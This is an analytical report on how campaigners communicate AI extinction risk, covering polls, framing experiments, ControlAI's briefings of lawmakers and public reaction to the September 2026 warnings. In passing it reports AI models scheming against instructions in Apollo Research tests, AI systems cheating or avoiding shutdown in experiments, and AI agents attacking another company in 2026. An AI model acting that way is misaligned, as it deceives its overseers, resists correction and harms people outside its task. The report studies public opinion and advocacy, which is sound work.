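Many people worry a lot about AI taking jobs but less about it causing extinction. In the October 2026 ABC News poll, the share of Americans who saw a high risk of AI destroying many jobs was 32 points larger than the share who saw a high risk of extinction. At least 32% must therefore have seen a high risk to jobs but not a high risk of extinction.

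A campaigner might still be able to lead them from one worry to the other. In the closest experiment, by Brodeur and colleagues, reading a paragraph about AI's electricity use made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, though not necessarily more worried about losing control of it.

A proper test of the idea would need a survey experiment with at least three groups. One would read about jobs and then extinction, another would read the same text about extinction after something unrelated to AI, and a third would read nothing about AI. If gradual framing works, the people who read about jobs first should be more worried about extinction than those who read the unrelated text first. Neither Trippenbach and colleagues nor Engagious ran such a comparison. The MaxDiff test compared the themes with each other, and both Engagious scripts started with present harms.

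The hope that concern about jobs will lead to useful rules has a different weakness. Trippenbach and colleagues illustrate this hope with suicides linked to chatbots, which could lead governments to require safety tests, independent audits and whistleblower protection. Those measures could also catch a system that is dangerous in other ways. The researchers compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy, though they call the comparison a heuristic, not a prediction.

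Jobs scored highest of the themes but are a harder case. Someone who fears unemployment will probably want retraining, income support or limits on automation, and a government could provide all of these without checking whether an AI system might escape control. Even that demand is uncertain, because Menon and Zhang found that warnings about automation raised concern about unemployment but not support for such policies.

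Trippenbach and colleagues warn that concern about children could also stall if governments stop at age restrictions for chatbots, which would calm the public without giving any regulator the power to inspect the most advanced systems. They say campaigners would have to deliberately connect each present harm to broader safety rules, and that companies might dismiss the concerns as a moral panic.

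## What speaks for stating the extinction risk outright?

Advocates who state the extinction risk outright have won more support than others told them to expect, at least from people who agreed to listen, which is a good reason to doubt that the subject is too strange for politics. But nobody seems to have compared direct and gradual framing on similar audiences, and most of the evidence comes from people who campaign to halt the most advanced AI.

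Some of these campaigners tried gradual framing first. A PauseAI organiser describes giving it up in a comment on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a 2025 essay by Nate Soares of MIRI. The organiser had thought that people who joined for any reason would come to care about the extinction risk, as people who go vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. Then Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group of 80,000 people, shared PauseAI's material, and none of its members responded. Campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. The organiser now wants extinction at the centre of every protest, even one about a company's broken promise.

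This is one person's experience, and a post about extinction might have done no better. But if hostility toward AI readily turned into support for stopping it, a group full of people like Owen, the illustrator, should have been easy to recruit from.

### Soares's argument

Soares thinks that people who understand the danger, especially those who work in policy, are too timid about naming it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

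1. Many advocates fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, but talk to politicians about something milder, such as terrorists using AI to make a bioweapon.
2. Listeners take their cue from the speaker. If an advocate seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, the listener will treat the belief as shameful.
3. Advocates who have raised the subject only with embarrassment therefore don't know how people would respond to a confident speaker. They may be mistaking their own discomfort for the audience's.
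4. People accept the central claim more readily than advocates expect.
5. Milder worries use up the meeting and can leave the listener confused about what the problem is. They also sound evasive, because people can often tell when a speaker is holding something back.

He uses "courage" to mean saying what the speaker thinks the real problem is, which can be done politely and while admitting that others disagree. One of his examples is "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." He calls it cowardly to say that AI-assisted bioweapons would be bad if the speaker is mainly worried about superintelligence. Someone who mainly fears bioweapons can talk about them without being cowardly.

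Soares supports his view of politicians with a story about a dinner in late 2024. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official, but the boldest remark was that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries: that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and that this could start within three years.

Soares's main example of evasiveness is SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, a friend of his who had helped write it concluded that it had already been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded the opposite. Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were describing AI regulation as a handicap in the race with China or a favour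 to big companies. This suggested to him that they had never seen the bill as being about extinction. He argues that someone who expected everyone to die would hardly respond by asking for annual reports.

### What the critics doubt

Soares admits that the veto fits both explanations. One commenter asked whom a stronger bill would have won over, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against this one would have had even more reason to oppose it. Soares answered that, as far as he could remember, he had expected an explicit bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. So the two sides partly want different things. An advocate who needs a few more votes this year has good reason not to mention extinction, while one who thinks that only much stronger laws would help has less to lose by doing so.

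The same commenter doubted that hesitancy had done much harm. Soares had suggested that arguing with each other over whether the chance of disaster is 25% or 90% leaves advocates sounding unsure in front of officials, even though both sides think the race to superintelligence is reckless. The commenter knew nobody who spoke to officials without conviction for that reason, and thought it did more harm that many people who worry about AI safety are employed by AI companies. The commenter also thought Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved.

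Soares replied that congressional staff were already receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023. He also credited advocates who had spoken bluntly for years, and experiments in which AI systems cheated or avoided being shut down. Neither he nor the person he was answering had figures, and the effects of advocacy and AI progress are hard to separate because both continued over the same period.

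The dinner story is weaker evidence than it seems, because the official already believed in the danger and nobody at the table had persuaded them. The commenter pointed out that it shows which beliefs politicians will accept, not how an advocate should voice them. Soares also mentions that people have suggested to him that officials may simply be saying what they think their supporters want to hear.

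Some people hesitate because they are undecided. A commenter who puts the risk closer to 25% said a badly designed halt could leave the world worse off, and compared demanding a halt to the way Iranians demanded an end to the Shah's rule without knowing what would replace it. Someone with this view can call the risk unacceptable but can't honestly call for AI development simply to stop.

Confidence can also backfire. If a speaker treats the danger as obvious, a listener who finds it far-fetched may feel they are being called stupid, and may keep their real objections to themselves. The critic who raised this recommends stating the concern plainly while admitting which parts are hard to believe. Soares agreed that speakers should consider what their listeners already think, so the two disagree little on this point.

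### Briefing British politicians

The best evidence that people will accept a direct warning comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to ban superintelligence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes meetings she held as a ControlAI policy adviser between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third of the politicians she met were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

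Most of these politicians had not sought out the subject. ControlAI wrote to them without an introduction and kept writing if they did not answer. Those who agreed to meet got a 45-minute briefing, usually from two advisers. They were more willing to listen than people who come across the subject by chance, but probably less interested at first than people who buy a ticket to a talk on AI risk. García Martínez says more politicians accepted than she had expected, but does not give a response rate.

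Around 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks such as help with a speech. They had few staff, hardly any of whom had time to study AI. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones.

García Martínez advises against opening with the bare claim that AI could cause extinction, because the listener will ask how, and an unknown policy adviser has little authority to answer. She instead showed politicians the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and let them read the list of signatories. Some were surprised to find the heads of AI companies on it, which gave her a chance to explain why those people were worried.

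She began by telling politicians that developers grow AI systems by training them on data and understand little of what goes on inside. She described tests by Apollo Research in which AI models schemed against their instructions, and pointed out that engineers have to prove a bridge is safe before anyone drives across it. She also brought newspaper articles, which politicians often asked to keep, and polls showing that the British public wanted regulation.

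This framing is direct, since it raises extinction at the start, but it relies on other people's authority, which makes it less persuasive when listeners distrust those people. Some politicians suspected that the executives were exaggerating to attract investment. Conservatives in the Engagious focus groups were likewise unmoved by similar warnings. García Martínez responded to the politicians by pointing to scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, and to employees who had risked millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

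Others revealed their assumptions only when she asked. One politician was sure that a company's board would stop any unacceptably risky project. She recommends asking such a person whether boards always prevent harm, because a general objection like "that won't happen" usually rests on a more specific belief that the speaker can discuss.

One in three of the politicians she met later backed the campaign publicly, although people had told ControlAI at the outset that lawmakers would never support such a strongly worded statement.

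The statement is milder than the conversation, however, and an MP could sign it without believing that AI is likely to kill anyone. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an evaluation co-written by lgonza, quotes it in full. The statement notes that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives have called reducing the extinction risk a global priority. It says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, praises specialised AI for helping science and public services, and asks Britain to introduce the binding regulation it has promised.

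### From one in three to one in two

The campaign has since grown. ControlAI (2026) reports that about half of the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support the campaign. According to lgonza, 125 politicians had signed by 5 May 2026, and the rate was 48.5%. The AI agents' attack on another company became public that summer, and the extinction warnings reached the front pages in September, so neither can explain these signatures.

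The rate may have risen from a third to a half because the briefings improved, AI became more prominent, or politicians were reassured by seeing colleagues' names on the list. Part of the rise may also come from a difference in counting, since the later rate includes only politicians who did not yet support the campaign when they met ControlAI, and García Martínez does not say whether hers does too.

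The 48.5% also leaves out everyone who signed by email or before the meeting started. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by then. Even if each was with a different politician who had not yet signed, only about 80 of the signatures would have followed a briefing, and around 45 people would have signed without one, apparently needing only a short written request.

The evaluation compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI recruited roughly 94 politicians a year with about three staff working on Parliament. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, had well-connected founders and a sympathetic press, and recruited about 87 in a year. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, recruited about 45 a year. The comparison is rough because the campaigns asked for different commitments. The evaluators also disclose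 that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that they let ControlAI comment on their draft.

By August 2026, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reported briefings with more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, and more than 30 supporters in Canada. ControlAI has briefed over 100 members of Congress and their staff, but its summary of that work counts meetings and constituents' messages rather than supporters, so there is no American count of supporters to compare with the British one.

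Signatures have led to debates and proposals, but not yet to a law. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In September the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted to ban superintelligence (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back it, but the government declined (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). Bills that individual members introduce without government support rarely become law (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*).

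ControlAI's *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* concludes that the main obstacle is that people have never heard the problem explained plainly, and that a single honest conversation is often enough to win them over. The briefings support the second claim. But about half of the politicians did not sign after hearing the case in plain terms, so lack of awareness can't be the only obstacle.

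The briefings also do not show that direct framing works better than gradual framing. ControlAI gave no politicians a briefing that began with jobs or children, and such a briefing might have won over more of them or fewer. The result is still useful, because a campaigner who saw extinction come last in the MaxDiff test could easily think that nobody will listen to it.

Politicians can also do more about the risk than the rest of the public can. This probably helps a frightening message, because fear appeals tend to work better when people believe they can do something. An MP, unlike Owen, can ask a question in Parliament or propose an amendment the following week. One commenter on Soares's essay, who described feeling dread at every headline about AI, said that ordinary people lose interest in the risk once they realise how little they can do about it.

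### The Harvard audience

The surveys at Soares's Harvard talk in March 2026 come closest to measuring how his own approach affects an audience. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes answering questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, before taking audience questions. Kestin and Soares compared the answers of the 89 people who completed both surveys.

| Measure | Before | After |
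|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the risk | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean estimate of the risk | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed | 73% | 85% |
| Very or completely confident in their estimate | 17% | 28% |

Kestin and Soares report that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the researchers used the midpoint of each range as its value, so the median can jump by 20 points when a few people near the middle move up one range. The mean rose by only about 6 points. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

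People who knew more about the subject changed their estimates less. Among those who had already heard a great deal about it, 22% raised their estimate and 3% lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The talk could have taught newcomers something real that the others already knew. The experts could also have noticed weaknesses in the argument that newcomers missed, but two people are too few to tell.

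An opt-in audience can distort such a result in either direction. People who choose to spend an evening at a talk on extinction risk are probably more open to the idea than Ruth is, which would make the talk look more persuasive than it would be elsewhere. But 93% of them already agreed that the risk should be a global priority, so the talk could win over few more people on that question. The effect on a sceptical audience could be larger, smaller or negative.

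The lack of a control group would be a problem even if the organisers had chosen the audience at random. Only a group that answered the same questions before and after an unrelated lecture could show how much people's estimates change without a talk about AI.

Forty of the 129 people who answered the first survey could not be matched to a second one. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the remaining 89 would look more persuaded than the whole audience was.

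### Talking to one person

Mikhail Samin says he is good at convincing people of AI's dangers in conversation. In *How to be convincing when talking to people about existential threat* (2025), he advises speakers to assume that the other person is intelligent, work out which facts they are missing, and supply them. He also advises answering the question the person asked rather than an easier related one. If speakers keep repeating a point, he suggests they stop and find out why it isn't getting through. With Ruth, this would mean asking about her experience with AI before mentioning extinction.

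Samin's advice fits what García Martínez learned from the politician who trusted company boards, but both are reporting practical experience. Neither measured whether the method changed listeners' minds more than a set speech would have. The method is also hard to use on a large audience that comes across the message by chance, because nobody can question viewers through an advertisement.

### The book and its qualifications

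The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states the extinction risk about as directly as possible. Soares's essay, published before the book, describes how people outside the field responded to advance copies. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. They also reached people they were only distantly connected to, including the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church and the actor Stephen Fry, and most of that group endorsed the book.

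Few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, and most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none would yet do so in public.

A commenter found this only moderately convincing, because authors and publishers work hard to collect the most flattering quotations and nobody expects them to be representative. Soares, replying to someone else in the discussion, said the endorsements would have been surprising even if he had picked only the best, because such praise is usually impossible to find. Both points seem right. The endorsements show that some respected people will publicly support a blunt warning, which could reassure an official who fears looking foolish. They are very weak evidence of how many ordinary readers would agree with it.

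After the book came out, some supporters complained that AI safety advocates had wasted the opportunity. In their view, the title was the kind of short, shocking claim that gets attention, but advocates responded with probabilities, alternative scenarios and reasons why things might turn out well. The public then concluded that the subject was complicated and probably less worrying than it had sounded. These supporters wanted everyone to raise the alarm first and add the details later.

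Many advocates, however, think the title is false. Two commenters on Soares's essay said so while agreeing with him that people should speak openly. Soares asks people to say what they actually believe, so these commenters would be going against his advice if they repeated the title. Samin also gives a practical reason to be accurate. AI companies have far more money to spend on persuasion, so he expects safety advocates to lose any contest of misleading arguments and to win only if the truth is on their side.

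Qualifications can still weaken a warning. In the small first round of the AI Impacts survey, some people changed their estimate after reading an argument with its counterarguments, and most of them lowered it. But an honest speaker can choose which qualifications to include. Someone who believes the chance of extinction is 25% can say, "I think there is a one-in-four chance that this kills everyone, and no company should be allowed to take it," without describing every scenario in which humanity survives.

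That sentence accurately states what the speaker believes, and it is still alarming. Soares objects much more to a different kind of caution, in which a speaker who believes the danger is large says that even a tiny chance of extinction would be worth preventing. Another commenter noted that people hear that argument about many things and have learned to ignore it. The argument also misrepresents how large the speaker thinks the danger is.

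## What changed when extinction warnings became front-page news in September 2026?

The extinction warnings of September 2026 reached a large part of the American public, but polls show little change in what people thought of AI. Most Americans told pollsters before the warnings that AI could threaten humanity, and about as many said so afterwards.

The front-page coverage was an unplanned test of describing AI risk directly to people who had not sought it out. Millions of them read that some of the researchers who build AI think it could kill everyone. Any change in opinion is hard to attribute to the coverage, because there was no comparison group that had not seen the news and several other things happening at the same time could have caused it.

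### The warnings

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI employee, resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports his claim that the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". His resignation post on X accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" and had more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

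The story grew when Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed with him. Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. He publicly put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

Estimates like Hubinger's were not new. Axios notes that Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" in 2025. According to Axios, people were surprised that leading researchers routinely discuss and calculate these odds. The odds themselves may not have surprised many readers, since the median participant in the AI Impacts survey gave 11% before reading any argument.

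People outside the companies also understood the 10% figure differently. AI researchers can use it as shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Other people compared it with the everyday risks they accept, and almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

### Company heads, Congress and the president

Amodei responded with a long essay asking America's top AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and had just joined its board, wrote that without better alignment methods he expected people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence. Within about a week, the public had heard similar warnings from the heads of the companies and from two other men, one who had quit and one who had stayed.

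In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. On 15 September he and Steve Bannon, a far-right former Trump adviser, were the main speakers at the Pro-Human Assembly, a forum in Washington. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called the same day for mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. Congress passed none of these measures before the midterm elections on 3 November, and the House was in recess until then.

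President Trump rejected Sanders's bill, saying America should lead the AI race, and called the warnings a "hoax". At the end of September he announced that six developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to voluntary safety principles, such as working with independent auditors. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* notes that the agreement sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it.

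### Why the polls gave such different figures

Politico commissioned the first large poll after the warnings. The research firm Public First ran it online on 13–15 September, asking American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certainly would, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one, which add up to the 63% in the headlines. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

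Landymore's title calls the majority of Americans "terrified", which goes well beyond what these answers show. Someone who sees a moderate risk of something happening one day may not be frightened of it.

Other pollsters soon asked about the same danger with different wording. CBS News found that most Americans worried about AI acting on its own to harm people. Quinnipiac University asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Reuters and Ipsos asked registered voters whether AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind.

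In October the polling group Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, which campaigns for strong AI regulation, surveyed voters in three states. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reports the results. Respondents said whether they agreed with a single statement, a format that tends to produce high agreement.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Answer counted | Share |
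|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Worried that AI will act on its own to harm people | Most |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Very or somewhat concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 30 September–5 October | Registered voters | AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | 62% |
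| ABC News | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | "High risk" of human extinction | 33% |
| Data for Progress | October | Over 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio | AI could eventually pose a risk to humanity's survival | 60–65% |

The figures of 73%, 63% and 33% differ mostly because the pollsters counted middling answers differently. Quinnipiac's 73% includes 35% who were only "somewhat concerned", and without them the figure is 38%. Politico's 63% falls to 37% without the people who saw a moderate risk. ABC's 33% includes only people who saw a high risk. On all three questions, 33% to 38% of Americans gave a strong answer.

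A smaller group, 17%, told Public First that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. That is close to the 20% who called this "very likely" in the Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025. But "almost certainly" is a stronger claim, so the share of people who are most convinced could have grown somewhat without the two figures showing it.

Quinnipiac's answers also suggest that many people did not focus on the specific danger Hubinger and Christiano had described, AI that nobody can control. Asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting autonomously. CBS News likewise found more worry about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. Misuse is part of AI risk too, but someone who fears only misuse might be content if the right people controlled the technology.

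Americans answered much like people in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, where Public First asked the same question. In each of the six countries, 55–65% of people saw at least a moderate risk, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the survey. An average of 12% across the six countries thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and Americans were a little more likely than average to say this.

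### Slower, but not necessarily stopped

Support for slowing AI down was broad after the warnings, but support for stopping it depended on the options each poll offered. Politico's poll offered a choice between pausing and continuing the development of more advanced AI, and 48% chose pausing while 31% chose continuing. Quinnipiac University's poll offered four options, and 30% said companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down.

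For a group such as MIRI, which wants a halt, the 30% is probably the better guide, because some people who chose the pause in Politico's poll would presumably have picked a milder option if there had been one. But opposition to superintelligence in particular may be wider, since a voter can oppose building it and still want better chatbots. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

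In the Associated Press-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times reported on 8 October, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, so concern about losing control of AI had not replaced concern about jobs.

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, was among the people interviewed for that report. He had evidently heard of the danger, since he brought up *The Terminator* himself, but he said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He said of AI's future, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", a view he shared with Owen.

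### Did opinion move?

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the reports that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. This measures the audience better than the 110 million views, because one person can account for several views and may not have read to the end. Some respondents may have exaggerated how closely they followed the story, but few campaigns reach anything close to that share of a country.

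The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% of respondents in the same poll thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. It was the highest share since the pollsters began asking in March.

A three-point rise in such a poll may be chance, because both the August and the September figures are uncertain. The September poll of 1,277 adults had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin of error of the difference is:

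√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

The true change could therefore be anywhere from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. Even if nobody had changed their mind, two such polls would differ by 3 points or more about one time in six.

Quinnipiac University asked an identically worded question before and after the warnings, and its result went slightly the other way. In March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in late September 53% did. The margin of error was 3.3 points in March (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*) and 3.5 in September. The same calculation gives a change of −2 points, give or take 4.8, so a rise of more than about 3 points is unlikely.

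However, neither question mentions extinction. Someone could believe Hubinger's estimate and still expect AI to be useful at work next week. The Reuters/Ipsos question about the future of humankind is more relevant. In the poll that ended on 5 October, 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and put that future at risk, roughly the same share as in August 2025, according to CNA.

This is the strongest evidence that the warnings did not create a new majority, because it concerns the danger itself and comes from the same pollsters. But more than a year passed between the two polls, so the share could have fallen and then jumped in September, or jumped in September and fallen back by October.

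Worry about extinction has changed before. On 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the open letter calling for a pause, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. Of these, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov repeated the question that November, 43% were. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a share of 36% in a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults that used nearly identical wording.

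The fall of about ten points from April 2023 is too large to be chance if the surveys are comparable. Worry most likely faded because the subject left the news. If so, any rise in September 2026 could also fade, and polls from the following weeks cannot show whether it lasted.

YouGov's September reports describe a larger shift in opinion than Quinnipiac or Reuters/Ipsos found. One, based on interviews from 18 to 21 September, is titled *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). After the same week of warnings, YouGov titled a British report *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Concern may have risen over several months for other reasons, but these reports are a reason not to conclude that the warnings had no effect. The other polls could easily have missed a rise of two or three points.

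The lack of visible change weakens the hope that Americans would turn against AI development once they heard the case plainly. It also weakens the theory that people push away thoughts of their own death, because the 62% figure was no lower than the year before.

The figures may have moved so little because many people already agreed that AI might threaten humanity, leaving fewer to persuade. Some people may have gone from vague agreement to real fear, which a yes-or-no question would not detect. AI may also have become a more important issue to people who had long believed the danger was real. Repeating Jain's question about voters' top two issues would therefore measure the effect of the September warnings better than asking again whether AI could end humanity.

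People could also have moved in opposite directions. If the warnings alarmed some Democrats while Trump's dismissal reassured some Republicans, the average would have stayed the same.

### Liberals and conservatives

Liberals have become much more worried about AI ending humanity, while conservatives are about as worried as they were in 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares the two years:

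| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

Much of the liberals' 19-point rise probably came before the September warnings. YouGov published the comparison by mid-September, so it may have done some or all of the interviews before Coxon resigned.

Answers to another long-running survey question support the same conclusion. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports a survey from June, three months before the warnings. Among liberal Democrats, the share more concerned than excited about AI in daily life had risen from 45% in 2023 to 63%, almost the same increase as in YouGov's figures. Among conservative Republicans, the share had fallen by 14 points. Among moderates in both parties, it had barely changed.

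Democrats have replaced Republicans as the party more concerned about AI. Between 2023 and June 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans and rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats. The national figure was 52% in both years because these shifts offset each other.

Conservatives' fear of extinction seems to have held up better than their general concern about AI. The national figure had dropped to 36% by late 2024, so conservatives may well have become less worried and then more worried again between their 45% and 44% readings.

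The political gap was smaller in the Politico poll, at 10 points compared with 17 in YouGov's. Landymore reports that 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. In both groups, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

This is partly because the pollsters divided people differently. Each candidate's voters include many moderates, whom YouGov left out when it compared liberals with conservatives. The pollsters also asked different questions. Two people can agree that the risk is moderate while only one is concerned about it, and a conservative who trusts American companies or hears the president call the danger a hoax may be less inclined to worry. In the three states Data for Progress polled, 54–60% of Republicans agreed that AI could eventually put humanity's survival at risk,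 though the ABC News poll found a wider gap in the share of people who rated that risk high.

Republicans and Democrats disagree more about how fast AI should develop. About three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans told the Associated Press and NORC that it was developing too fast. In the Politico poll, 58% of Harris voters wanted a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters. Nearly half of Trump voters thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Campaigners may find it easier to persuade conservatives that the danger exists than that slowing down is a sensible response.

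### What else was happening

Even a clear rise in worry would have been hard to attribute to Coxon and Hubinger. The attack on another company by OpenAI's agents, which had horrified many people in the Engagious focus groups, became public over the summer. It may have made the September warnings more believable, or it may already have raised public worry before the August Reuters/Ipsos poll, which would make that poll's figure of 36% a poor baseline.

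The companies' calls for a slowdown came so soon after Coxon's post that polls cannot separate their effects. Someone who told Public First on 14 September that AI posed a significant risk might have been thinking of Coxon, Hubinger or Amodei's essay. The difference matters to campaigners, who cannot count on the head of an AI company to call for a slowdown when they need one.

The election campaign was also making AI a political subject. Candidates argued about data centres, and political committees with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic had spent more than $55 million on the 2026 races. In the three states Data for Progress polled, about 85% of voters were concerned about AI companies and executives spending to influence the midterms. Anger about that spending might make people answer any poll question about AI more pessimistically, including questions about human survival.

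## Whom do wary audiences believe?

The best-known extinction warnings come largely from people who build AI, and Americans trust the heads of companies far less than scientists, friends or people like themselves to tell the truth about AI. Campaigners can look for others to give the warning, but the evidence about whom people say they trust is much better than the evidence about who persuades them.

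### Are the warnings advertising?

Critics have suspected for years that AI companies warn about extinction because it is good for business. In 2023 the law professor Ryan Calo wrote in Undark that "doomsaying is great marketing", because it implies that AI is very powerful, that the people working on it are important, and that any business that ignores it will fall behind. Calo also thought extinction risk was a cheap distraction. Dealing with biased software or AI's energy use costs money, whereas he expected action on extinction to consist of vague white papers, workshops and research donations.

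His prediction looks half right. The voluntary principles that six developers accepted in September 2026 put little burden on them, but the ban on superintelligence that Bernie Sanders proposed would put a heavy one on them. As for distraction, Hoes and Gilardi found little evidence in their experiments that reading about catastrophe makes people care less about present harms.

In *Dear AI Companies* (June 2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that AI companies should stop work and try to stop everyone else if they believe their own warnings. If they don't, he says, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He compares them to a carmaker that announces its trucks may burst into flames and says it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist.

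Newport's dilemma is about how AI companies should behave and doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous. Companies can believe a product is dangerous and keep selling it, as one of his readers pointed out, citing oil companies in the 1970s. PauseAI and MIRI already want AI companies to stop, so a campaigner who hears this objection from Ruth, the paralegal, can agree with the part about how the companies should behave, which is easier than defending them.

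Richard Seymour accepts that the warnings are sincere, so proof of their sincerity would not answer his criticism. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), he calls them "criti-hype", a term for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. He doesn't doubt that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger believe what they said in September, but he argues that a machine that could destroy everyone also sounds worth a huge share of society's money. The fear even gives careful people a reason to build it before careless people do.

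The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion in early 2026, 17 days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay about AI's catastrophic risks. The warnings haven't frightened investors away, but the timing is poor evidence that they attracted any, because investors had plenty of other reasons to want a share of a leading AI company.

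The warnings could be true even if they bring in money. A vaccine maker profits from warnings about an epidemic, but the epidemic may still come. Seymour therefore needs a separate argument that the danger is imaginary. He says that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, so it cannot want to avoid being switched off. But the warning is about what such systems do, and the agents that attacked another company in the summer of 2026 did so whether or not they "wanted" anything.

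### Witnesses with less to gain

The usual reply to the marketing argument is that people with nothing to sell say the same thing. Coxon expected the suspicion and wrote in his resignation post, "This is not a marketing stunt", according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). He added that executives often tone down in public the fears they express in private.

Coxon's finances became part of the story at once. The headline of Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, said that he had given up his Anthropic equity, but he left before he owned any. Anthropic's employees receive their first shares after six months, and he left after four, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He still owned shares in OpenAI.

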